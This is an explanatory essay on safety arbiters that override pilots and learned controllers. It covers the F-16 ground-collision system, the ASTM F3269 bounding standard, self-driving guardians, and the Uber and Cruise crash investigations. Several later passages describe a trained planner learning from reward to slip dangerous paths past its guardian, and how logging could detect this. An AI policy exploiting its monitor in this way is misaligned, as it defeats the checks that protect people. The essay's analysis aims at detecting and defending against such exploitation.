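The longest service record of an automatic override comes from the F-16 fighter. In September 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which stops pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. They can happen when a pilot passes out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up, or concentrates too long on a target.

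### Waiting until the last moment

The software predicts the aircraft's path from its position and performance, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, the system takes control at the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It then hands control back. The pilot can also override it.

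This is switching with a fixed fallback, and the last moment is the latest point from which the fallback still clears the ground. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 250 m/s towards flat ground, takes 1.5 seconds to roll level, and then pulls up at 5 g. About 1 g offsets gravity, and the other 4 g bends the aircraft's path into an arc with a radius of about 1,600 m. In a 45-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 265 m during the roll and 465 m during the pull-up, so the system must act by a height of about 730 m. In a 10-degree dive, it can wait until about 90 m.

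Waiting this long lets pilots fly low on purpose. Shapiro lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The design paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. A needless 5 g pull-up could cause an accident, for instance in close formation.

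### Twelve or thirteen pilots

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, which the Air Force laboratory helped develop, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which also helped develop it, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin's figures are probably just more recent, since AFRL had earlier reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Both pilot counts already exceed the ten lives that, according to Shapiro, the Air Force expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

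These cases are good evidence that the override works, because it's fairly clear what would have happened without it. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart, and an unconscious pilot can't pull out of a dive. But it can take a recording to establish whether the pilot or the system flew the recovery. Shapiro tells of an instructor who saw a student's jet pull out of a dive and didn't know which had done it until they watched the cockpit video.

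The count is less useful for judging how often the system fails, because neither organisation gives the number of equipped aircraft that have hit the ground anyway, or the hours that equipped aircraft have flown. Missing flying hours have been a problem for the programme before. The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted it on the basis of accident data. When Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003, the study he received had no flying hours to compare with the accidents. Once he added them, it was clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated.

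AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.2% in similar conditions. But tests like these don't cover every way the system could miss a crash. For example, a mast missing from the terrain map would not trigger a recovery.

### Unneeded interventions

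Lockheed Martin and Shapiro give no rate of unneeded interventions for the F-16. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) shows why that rate matters. The researchers tested a related NASA system for small aircraft in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, and it prevented 98.5% of collisions with the ground. But when they applied it to recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, they found that it would have intervened needlessly in over 30% of them.

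Many of these interventions were near airports, where aircraft descend on purpose. Some happened while pilots were practising emergency landings or touching down and taking off again, and errors in the recorded altitudes caused others. Hook and colleagues conclude that this version needs more tuning. The related F-16 system presumably does far better, since pilots have flown with it for over a decade. A protection rate of 98.5% alone clearly doesn't make an arbiter usable.

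### A pilot is not trained against the arbiter

Auto GCAS overrides a human pilot, who wants to avoid the ground and gains nothing by triggering the system. Most pilots never need it. Defense News reports that James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, described it as a backup and said pilots still had to watch the terrain.

A policy trained with Auto GCAS on, and without a penalty for interventions, could come to rely on the system for every pull-up or learn to fly where the system fails to intervene. The F-16 record shows that a late, fixed recovery can work for years in real aircraft, but it provides no evidence about either problem.

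### Learned agents in a real fighter

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is the US Air Force Test Pilot School's heavily modified F-16. Between December 2022 and September 2023, learned agents flew it in a programme run with DARPA, the US military's research agency. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

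Safety pilots on board could disengage the agents at any time with an independent switch. Kohler says they never had to do so during the dogfights. According to Defense News, the two pilots in the cockpit monitored the aircraft and switched between agents, and engineers sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was flying.

The agents' task had to include safety rules. In an earlier simulated contest, agents had beaten human pilots five times out of five but had not learned to follow rules such as those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The published accounts don't describe how the later agents learned these rules, or report how often software limits blocked or changed their commands. Officials declined to say how often the X-62A won. For arbitration, the missing intervention figures matter more than the score, because they would show whether the agents respected the limits by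 themselves or the software kept correcting them.

Even if the pilots never needed to take over in the 21 flights, the true rate of necessary takeovers could still be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The agents and the software also kept changing, so the flights did not test one fixed system. The flights show that a learned agent can fly a real fighter close to another aircraft under human supervision, which is a major step beyond simulation. In April 2024, the programme was planning more matches in other scenarios.

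### A standard for bounding untrusted software

Certifying aircraft software normally requires detailed evidence of how its developers specified, built and tested it. Developers often can't produce this evidence for a neural network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269-21, allows them to leave the network uncertified if certified components around it can keep the aircraft safe.

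Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the approach back to the Simplex architecture. They explain the revision that led to the 2021 edition, in which the untrusted part is called the *complex function*. The components around it are:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency;
- a safety monitor, which watches the aircraft, the complex function or both for misbehaviour;
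- one or more recovery functions, which can keep the aircraft safe;
- a switch, which hands control to a recovery function when the monitor commands it.

The safety monitor overrides the complex function when the two disagree. The components surrounding the complex function must meet the level of assurance that its job would normally require. If an error in that job could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function all need the highest level.

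The standard also requires *coverage*, meaning that wherever the complex function may operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. For example, if a drone's only recovery function is a parachute that needs 50 m of height to open, the developers must either forbid the learned controller to fly below 50 m or add a recovery function that works there.

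A human can serve as the complex function or as a recovery function. The standard's worked examples include a ground-collision avoidance system and a machine-learning autopilot, so the same design covers overriding a human pilot, as in the F-16, and overriding a learned policy.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the committee left much of the implementation to developers, including how to switch between several recovery functions. Developers who follow the standard therefore still need to prove that each recovery function works from every state in which the monitor might activate it. ASTM also expects the approach to let developers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. That is reasonable if the safety proof holds for any policy, but not if the monitor is a trained network tested only with the old policy.

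### Waymo's validation layer

Car companies have published much less about their arbiters. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory its driving software proposes. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called this layer "AI-based" and a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to check trajectories against traffic laws and physical constraints. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale.

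The validation layer therefore overrides the planner, but Waymo doesn't say what the car does after a trajectory is rejected. It could switch to another proposal, a stored plan or an emergency stop, each of which has a different safety argument. Waymo also gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how many rejections are unnecessary, or how many dangerous trajectories it approves.

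An "AI-based" checker can enforce "hard" constraints, but the combination is only as reliable as its learned part, as with RoboGuard's rules. It is also unclear how separate the validation layer is from the planner. Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one large model that combines camera, lidar and radar data, generates trajectories, and produces signals for checking them. The networks in the car are smaller models trained to imitate larger versions. If the validation layer relies on the same combined sensor data as the planner, both could miss an object that is absent from that data.

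Waymo trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, where another model, the Critic, helps evaluate its behaviour. Waymo doesn't say in the posts whether the validation layer is on during this training, or whether its rejections reduce the reward. The experiments with docking spacecraft and small drones suggest that these choices affect how much the planner comes to rely on the layer.

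### NVIDIA's two stacks

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's dual stack. NVIDIA says the learned system does the core driving, while the classical system runs in parallel and adds "redundancy and safety guardrails". According to TechDefused, the classical system took five to seven years to develop, and engineers can trace its decisions. A "policy and safety evaluator" determines which system is active at any moment.

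The evaluator decides which system controls the car, so neither always prevails. NVIDIA's published descriptions don't include the rule the evaluator follows, how often the classical system takes over, or how long it keeps control. The evaluator might switch to the classical system whenever the learned system's plan fails a safety check, or whenever the learned system's confidence is low. The first rule could give the car a guarantee like that of Simplex, provided that the classical system can always recover. Under the second, the car would follow a mistaken plan if the learned system was confident in it.

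The CLA was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025, and NVIDIA says its active safety features contributed to the score. The score covers the whole car, so it doesn't show how well the evaluator chooses between the two systems. NVIDIA has since announced the same pairing for the Mercedes-Benz S-Class.

### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published an explicit rule. A *primary* system proposes, for example, where the lane runs or which path to take. A *guardian* checks whether that proposal is valid, and a *fallback* makes its own. The car follows the primary's proposal if it passes the guardian's check, and the fallback's otherwise.

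Mobileye presents the use of a guardian to check the primary system's choice as a form of majority voting for questions with more than two answers. If a camera, a radar and a lidar vote on whether to brake, at least two of them will always agree. If three systems propose going left, right and straight on, there is no majority, but a guardian can still accept or reject the primary system's choice.

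Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state a theorem about the rule. If each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of order ε². It's easy to see why. If each fails with probability exactly ε, the car follows a bad proposal in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian wrongly approves it, with probability ε².
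- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is also wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary is right, the guardian wrongly rejects it and the fallback is wrong, again with probability ε²(1 − ε).

The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. If each system fails once in 1,000 decisions, the combination fails about three times in a million decisions.

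Under this rule, nothing checks the fallback's proposal. The calculation allows for errors in that proposal, but assumes they are independent of errors in the other two systems. Mobileye's descriptions of the scheme don't include measurements of how often each system fails, how often two fail together, or how often the guardian rejects the primary.

### When two checks fail together

Mobileye applies the same reasoning to perception. One of its subsystems uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each builds a complete model of the surroundings. In Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Amnon Shashua, the company's chief executive, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. Mobileye says the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities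 of missing it.

Validating each subsystem separately requires much less testing. If each subsystem fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* therefore claims that tens of thousands of hours of data can validate each subsystem, whereas a system that merges its sensors early would need hundreds of millions of hours.

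Multiplying the two failure rates gives the rate of joint failure only if the failures are independent. Suppose two detectors each miss one object in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same object one time in a million. But suppose all the misses happen in heavy spray, which affects 1% of encounters and makes each detector miss 10% of objects. Each detector still misses one object in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures are independent within the spray, both miss the same object in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all encounters, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

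In general, if two checks each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.001, a correlation of just 0.01 makes joint failures 11 times as common as the product predicts.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) works through this problem for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without requiring the driver to watch the road. In the paper's simplified design, a comfort-oriented planner normally drives. Separate camera, radar and lidar channels each check the distance to obstacles, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three signal for one. One faulty channel therefore can't cause a needless stop or prevent a necessary one.

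They illustrate the benefit with an example of 1,000 encounters in which the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the sensors' failure probabilities at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the combined system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so assuming independence cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

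The engineers can't test that assumption with the same 1,000 encounters. In the spray example, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters would contain no joint failure.

Werling and colleagues don't rely on the simple product in practice. They note that radar and lidar can both struggle to separate stationary objects from the background, and that rain can both shorten detection distances and lengthen braking distances. They therefore look for shared causes in test-track experiments, estimate each sensor's performance separately for each type of dangerous situation, and combine the results in a model that includes the dependencies. This is much better than assuming independence, but the model can include only the shared causes that engineers have thought of or found.

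Different sensors don't help if the software behind them has the same gap. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both miss an overturned lorry if the recordings don't include one. BMW trains its three channels on separate data sets for this reason, and checks the shared training tools for errors. But separate recordings from the same roads may still lack the same rare objects. Components outside the channels can also be a common weakness. In the simplified BMW design, all three safety checks use the car's own speed, so a wrong speed reading could affect all of them.

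Training the planner with the guardian in place can make their errors dependent in another way. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 decisions, and the guardian wrongly approves one dangerous path in 1,000 in tests. Multiplying these rates gives one approved dangerous path per million decisions. But if the planner has learned from reward which dangerous paths get through, the guardian may approve half of them, making the true rate one in 2,000 decisions. The planner would be getting past the guardian much as the *Road Runner* policy got past its Blocker, and this could happen even if their sensors and training data were completely separate.

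### What millions of miles can show

In December 2025, after its cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, Waymo reported that they had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. By August 2026, the cars had driven more than 200 million miles. The crash record is strong evidence about the safety of the whole system on the roads where it operates, but it doesn't show how much of that safety comes from the validation layer.

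Two hypothetical fleets each drive 200 million miles. In the first, the planner proposes a dangerous path once every million miles, and the arbiter stops 95% of them. In the second, the planner proposes one every 20 million miles, and the arbiter stops none. About ten dangerous paths get through in each fleet. If the arbiter broke down, about 200 would get through in the first fleet over the same distance, but still only about ten in the second.

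A company can count the rejected trajectories in its own logs and replay them in simulation to estimate how many would have ended in a crash. Missed interventions are harder to find because the log shows only an approved trajectory, so someone has to look for them in records of crashes, near misses and a sample of ordinary driving. A low number of rejections could mean that the planner is good or that the arbiter overlooks its mistakes.

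Fleet mileage also combines many versions of the software. Waymo regularly retrains its driving models, so most of the 200 million miles come from earlier planners, perhaps checked by earlier versions of the layer. Those miles are relevant if the changes are small, but they can't establish how a new planner and its arbiter behave together.

The direct way to test an arbiter is to run the same planner with and without it, which no company would do with passengers on a public road. *SafetyNet* (2021) ran this test in simulation, using a learned planner and a rule-based fallback layer. Turning the layer on reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, while overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. Simulated traffic may lack the situations that matter most on real roads, but the test measures the arbiter's own benefits and drawbacks, which Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye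 do not report for their systems.

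## Accident investigations

Crash investigators can sometimes reconstruct what each part of a self-driving system detected, what it proposed, and which rule decided the outcome. They did so for crashes involving an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's data.

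| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the pedestrian | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
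| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppressed hard braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of this time and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

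The system predicted an object's movement from its class and past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. As a result, it detected the pedestrian for more than four seconds without recognizing that she was crossing the road.

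The system predicted a clear path until 1.5 seconds before impact. Until then it did not propose braking, so there was no disagreement to arbitrate.

### One second without braking

Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s², and the deceleration could rise by at most 5 m/s³ (a limit on *jerk*). If braking within these limits would prevent a collision, the car braked. If preventing the collision required more, the following rule applied:

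1. The system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over.
2. If braking within the limits could now prevent the collision, the car braked.
3. Otherwise the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking for one second because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. As an arbitration rule, this gave the existing plan priority over the emergency brake when braking was most needed. The operator was the fallback, but the system did not warn her when the suppression began.

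The second step could rarely help with a real hazard. The wait began only when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision, and the car was closer a second later. Unless the hazard moved or the system found a way around it, the test was bound to fail again. The F-16's ground-collision system also waits to avoid needless interventions, but it acts while its fallback can still prevent the crash.

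The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. When suppression began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the point of impact. A rough calculation shows that braking immediately within the limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

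A false alarm can also do harm, because a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash. If an alarm is real with probability *p*, immediate braking is better when *p* times the harm from waiting exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm from a needless stop. If waiting does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever *p* is above about 1%. Uber's fixed delay did not depend on either the probability or the harm. The car could also have braked moderately while it checked the alarm.

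The NTSB accepted that a brief delay in braking might be reasonable in an experimental system that makes many errors, but concluded that preventing hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. Uber later removed both the delay and this restriction, and reported no increase in false alarms. By then, however, it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

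The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had been streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and still prevent it. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. People are bad at watching automation that seldom fails, and Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. Uber's arbiter used the operator as its fallback without checking whether she was paying attention.

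### Switching off the Volvo's brakes

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for which system should take priority if both commanded braking.

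Uber avoided conflicting commands by giving its own system sole authority. As a result, the Volvo system could not brake when Uber's system failed to detect a hazard, or detected one but did not brake.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency brake would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations, mostly by giving her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed would have been below 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they are supported by a physical test in which Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

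The NTSB concluded that disabling the Volvo systems without fully replacing their capabilities had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber resolved both technical obstacles by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo on a priority rule that depends on the circumstances. The Volvo systems then stayed on during automated driving.

Under a simpler rule, the car would follow whichever braking command is stronger. This would preserve both systems' ability to respond to hazards but also combine their false alarms. If each system brakes needlessly once every 10,000 miles, on different occasions, the car does so once every 5,000 miles. Stronger braking can also be the wrong choice when a lorry is close behind. The priority rule therefore needs careful design, but switching one system off removes its protection in every situation.

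### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise (2024) published a technical review that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering firm, with many details redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined its timelines with those in a legal review that Cruise had also commissioned. Measured from the taxi's impact with the pedestrian, the main events were:

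- **0.78 seconds before:** the pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane, when the taxi was 21.5 feet from the point where it hit her.
- **0.25 seconds before:** the taxi began to brake and steer away.
- **Impact:** the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.
- **1.78 seconds after:** the taxi stopped.
- **1.83 seconds after:** it began moving again to pull over.
- **5.8 seconds after:** a discrepancy in wheel rotation triggered a stop.
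- **8.8 seconds after:** the taxi came to rest.

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed.

The software located the impact using its record of the pedestrian's position just before the collision, which Exponent found was wrong. The pedestrian was so low and close to the car that the relevant laser scanners could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. If it had correctly identified a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop.

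A second error, in the taxi's map, contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled, so the software did not classify the taxi's position as a suitable place to stop.

The car's failure to recognise the object as a pedestrian did not affect its choice of response, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person. This cautious default allowed for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but not about where the person was.

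### Why pulling over was unsafe

Pulling over was meant to bring the taxi to a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this is only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Moving out of traffic may be safer than blocking a lane after a minor side collision, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car.

The proofs for switching assume accurate sensing and a fallback that is safe from the state in which it takes over. Here the software selected a fallback that suited its estimate of the situation but not the actual situation. Better steering or braking would not have corrected the choice of fallback.

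Despite the uncertainty, staying still was a better option. It might have blocked traffic, but it would have been acceptable after either a frontal or a side collision. The shields of Carr and colleagues allow an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations. If the taxi had kept open the possibility that the pedestrian was underneath, such a rule would have prevented it from moving.

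The taxi had evidence for that possibility. It had last correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. Koopman argues that because the car had recently lost track of a pedestrian, it should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving. Those staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi had waited only about a twentieth of a second. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged such a design. If so, this was another case of accepting danger to avoid unnecessary stops.

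The dragging ended because the pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's motion and made one wheel rotate differently from the others. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the taxi, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel sensors could trigger a stop even though the software's record of the pedestrian's position was wrong, but only after she had suffered further harm.

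There is less agreement about the initial collision. Exponent calculated that a braking command at 0.78 seconds would have avoided contact, but concluded that the collision might still have been unavoidable. Koopman stresses that the taxi could have responded earlier to the danger in the next lane. Koopman also advises readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible. Exponent's finding that an attentive human would not have driven on after the impact is therefore more convincing, because it counts against Cruise.

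Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said that the updated version would have kept the taxi stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles, and at those rates the chance of such a collision over that distance is only about 5% to 39%. The cars could easily have driven that far without a collision that revealed the flaw.

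### Investigations in 2026

A 2026 investigation concerned an override in the opposite direction, by a driver. In June, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

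The pedal record helps establish whether the driver or the software was in control. To judge the rule that gave the pedal priority, investigators would also need to know what the software proposed at that moment. A driver must be able to override faulty software, but a rule that always gives the accelerator priority offers no protection when the driver presses it by mistake.

Another federal investigation, covering 3.2 million Teslas, began after crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. As in the Cruise crash, the fallback depends on the software recognising the situation. Without an alert, a driver who relies on it may not take over, although an attentive driver still might.

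US regulators are also examining whether Waymo has fixed the problem of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), reports of such incidents continued after a software update. Waymo's validation layer is supposed to check proposed paths against traffic laws. Its logs could show whether the layer approved these paths because it failed to detect the buses' stop signals, applied the wrong rule, or never received the relevant information.

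### What investigators would need to log

Designers had written the rules that suppressed Uber's braking and selected Cruise's response. Neither the Uber report nor the Cruise review describes a policy that had learned to exploit its arbiter. But a crash investigation could easily miss such exploitation, because a single bad approval looks the same whether the policy found the gap in the arbiter by chance or through training.

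Uber's system recorded its planned and executed actions, which let the NTSB identify the suppressed braking. Volvo's emergency braking systems were off, so the module that normally logs their activity recorded nothing about them. Investigators had to use simulations and tests to estimate what those systems would have done. A disabled controller could instead keep running in shadow mode, recording the actions it proposes without executing them.

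To detect exploitation, a log would need to include, for each decision:

- the policy's original proposal and the action the car carried out;
- the arbiter's verdict, its reason, and how close the proposal was to the limit;
- the sensor data and the description of the scene that the arbiter used;
- the fallback's proposal, even if the arbiter did not select it;
- the exact versions of the policy and the arbiter.

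A log of overrides omits the dangerous proposals that the arbiter approved, so investigators also need a sample of approved actions from ordinary driving. If one approved action in 10,000 is dangerous, they need to sample about 30,000 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous action. A car that makes ten decisions a second produces that many in 50 minutes, but checking them takes much longer. A slower, stricter checker could select suspicious cases for people to review.

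Suppose such a review finds that the arbiter wrongly approves 1% of an older policy's dangerous proposals and 40% of the current policy's. The current policy may be exploiting the arbiter, or it may be driving in harder conditions. Investigators could replay both policies in the same situations to find out which explanation is right. Proposals that cluster just inside a limit are weaker evidence of exploitation, since the best legitimate action is often close to the limit too.

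Training records can provide stronger evidence. They should show whether the arbiter was on, which action received the reward, and whether overrides carried a penalty. If dangerous proposals that the arbiter misses become more common as they earn more reward, the policy has probably learned to exploit the arbiter's error. Engineers can test this by correcting the error in a copy of the training environment and retraining the policy from the same starting point. If the policy no longer makes these proposals, or exploits a different error instead, the original error probably sustained the behaviour.
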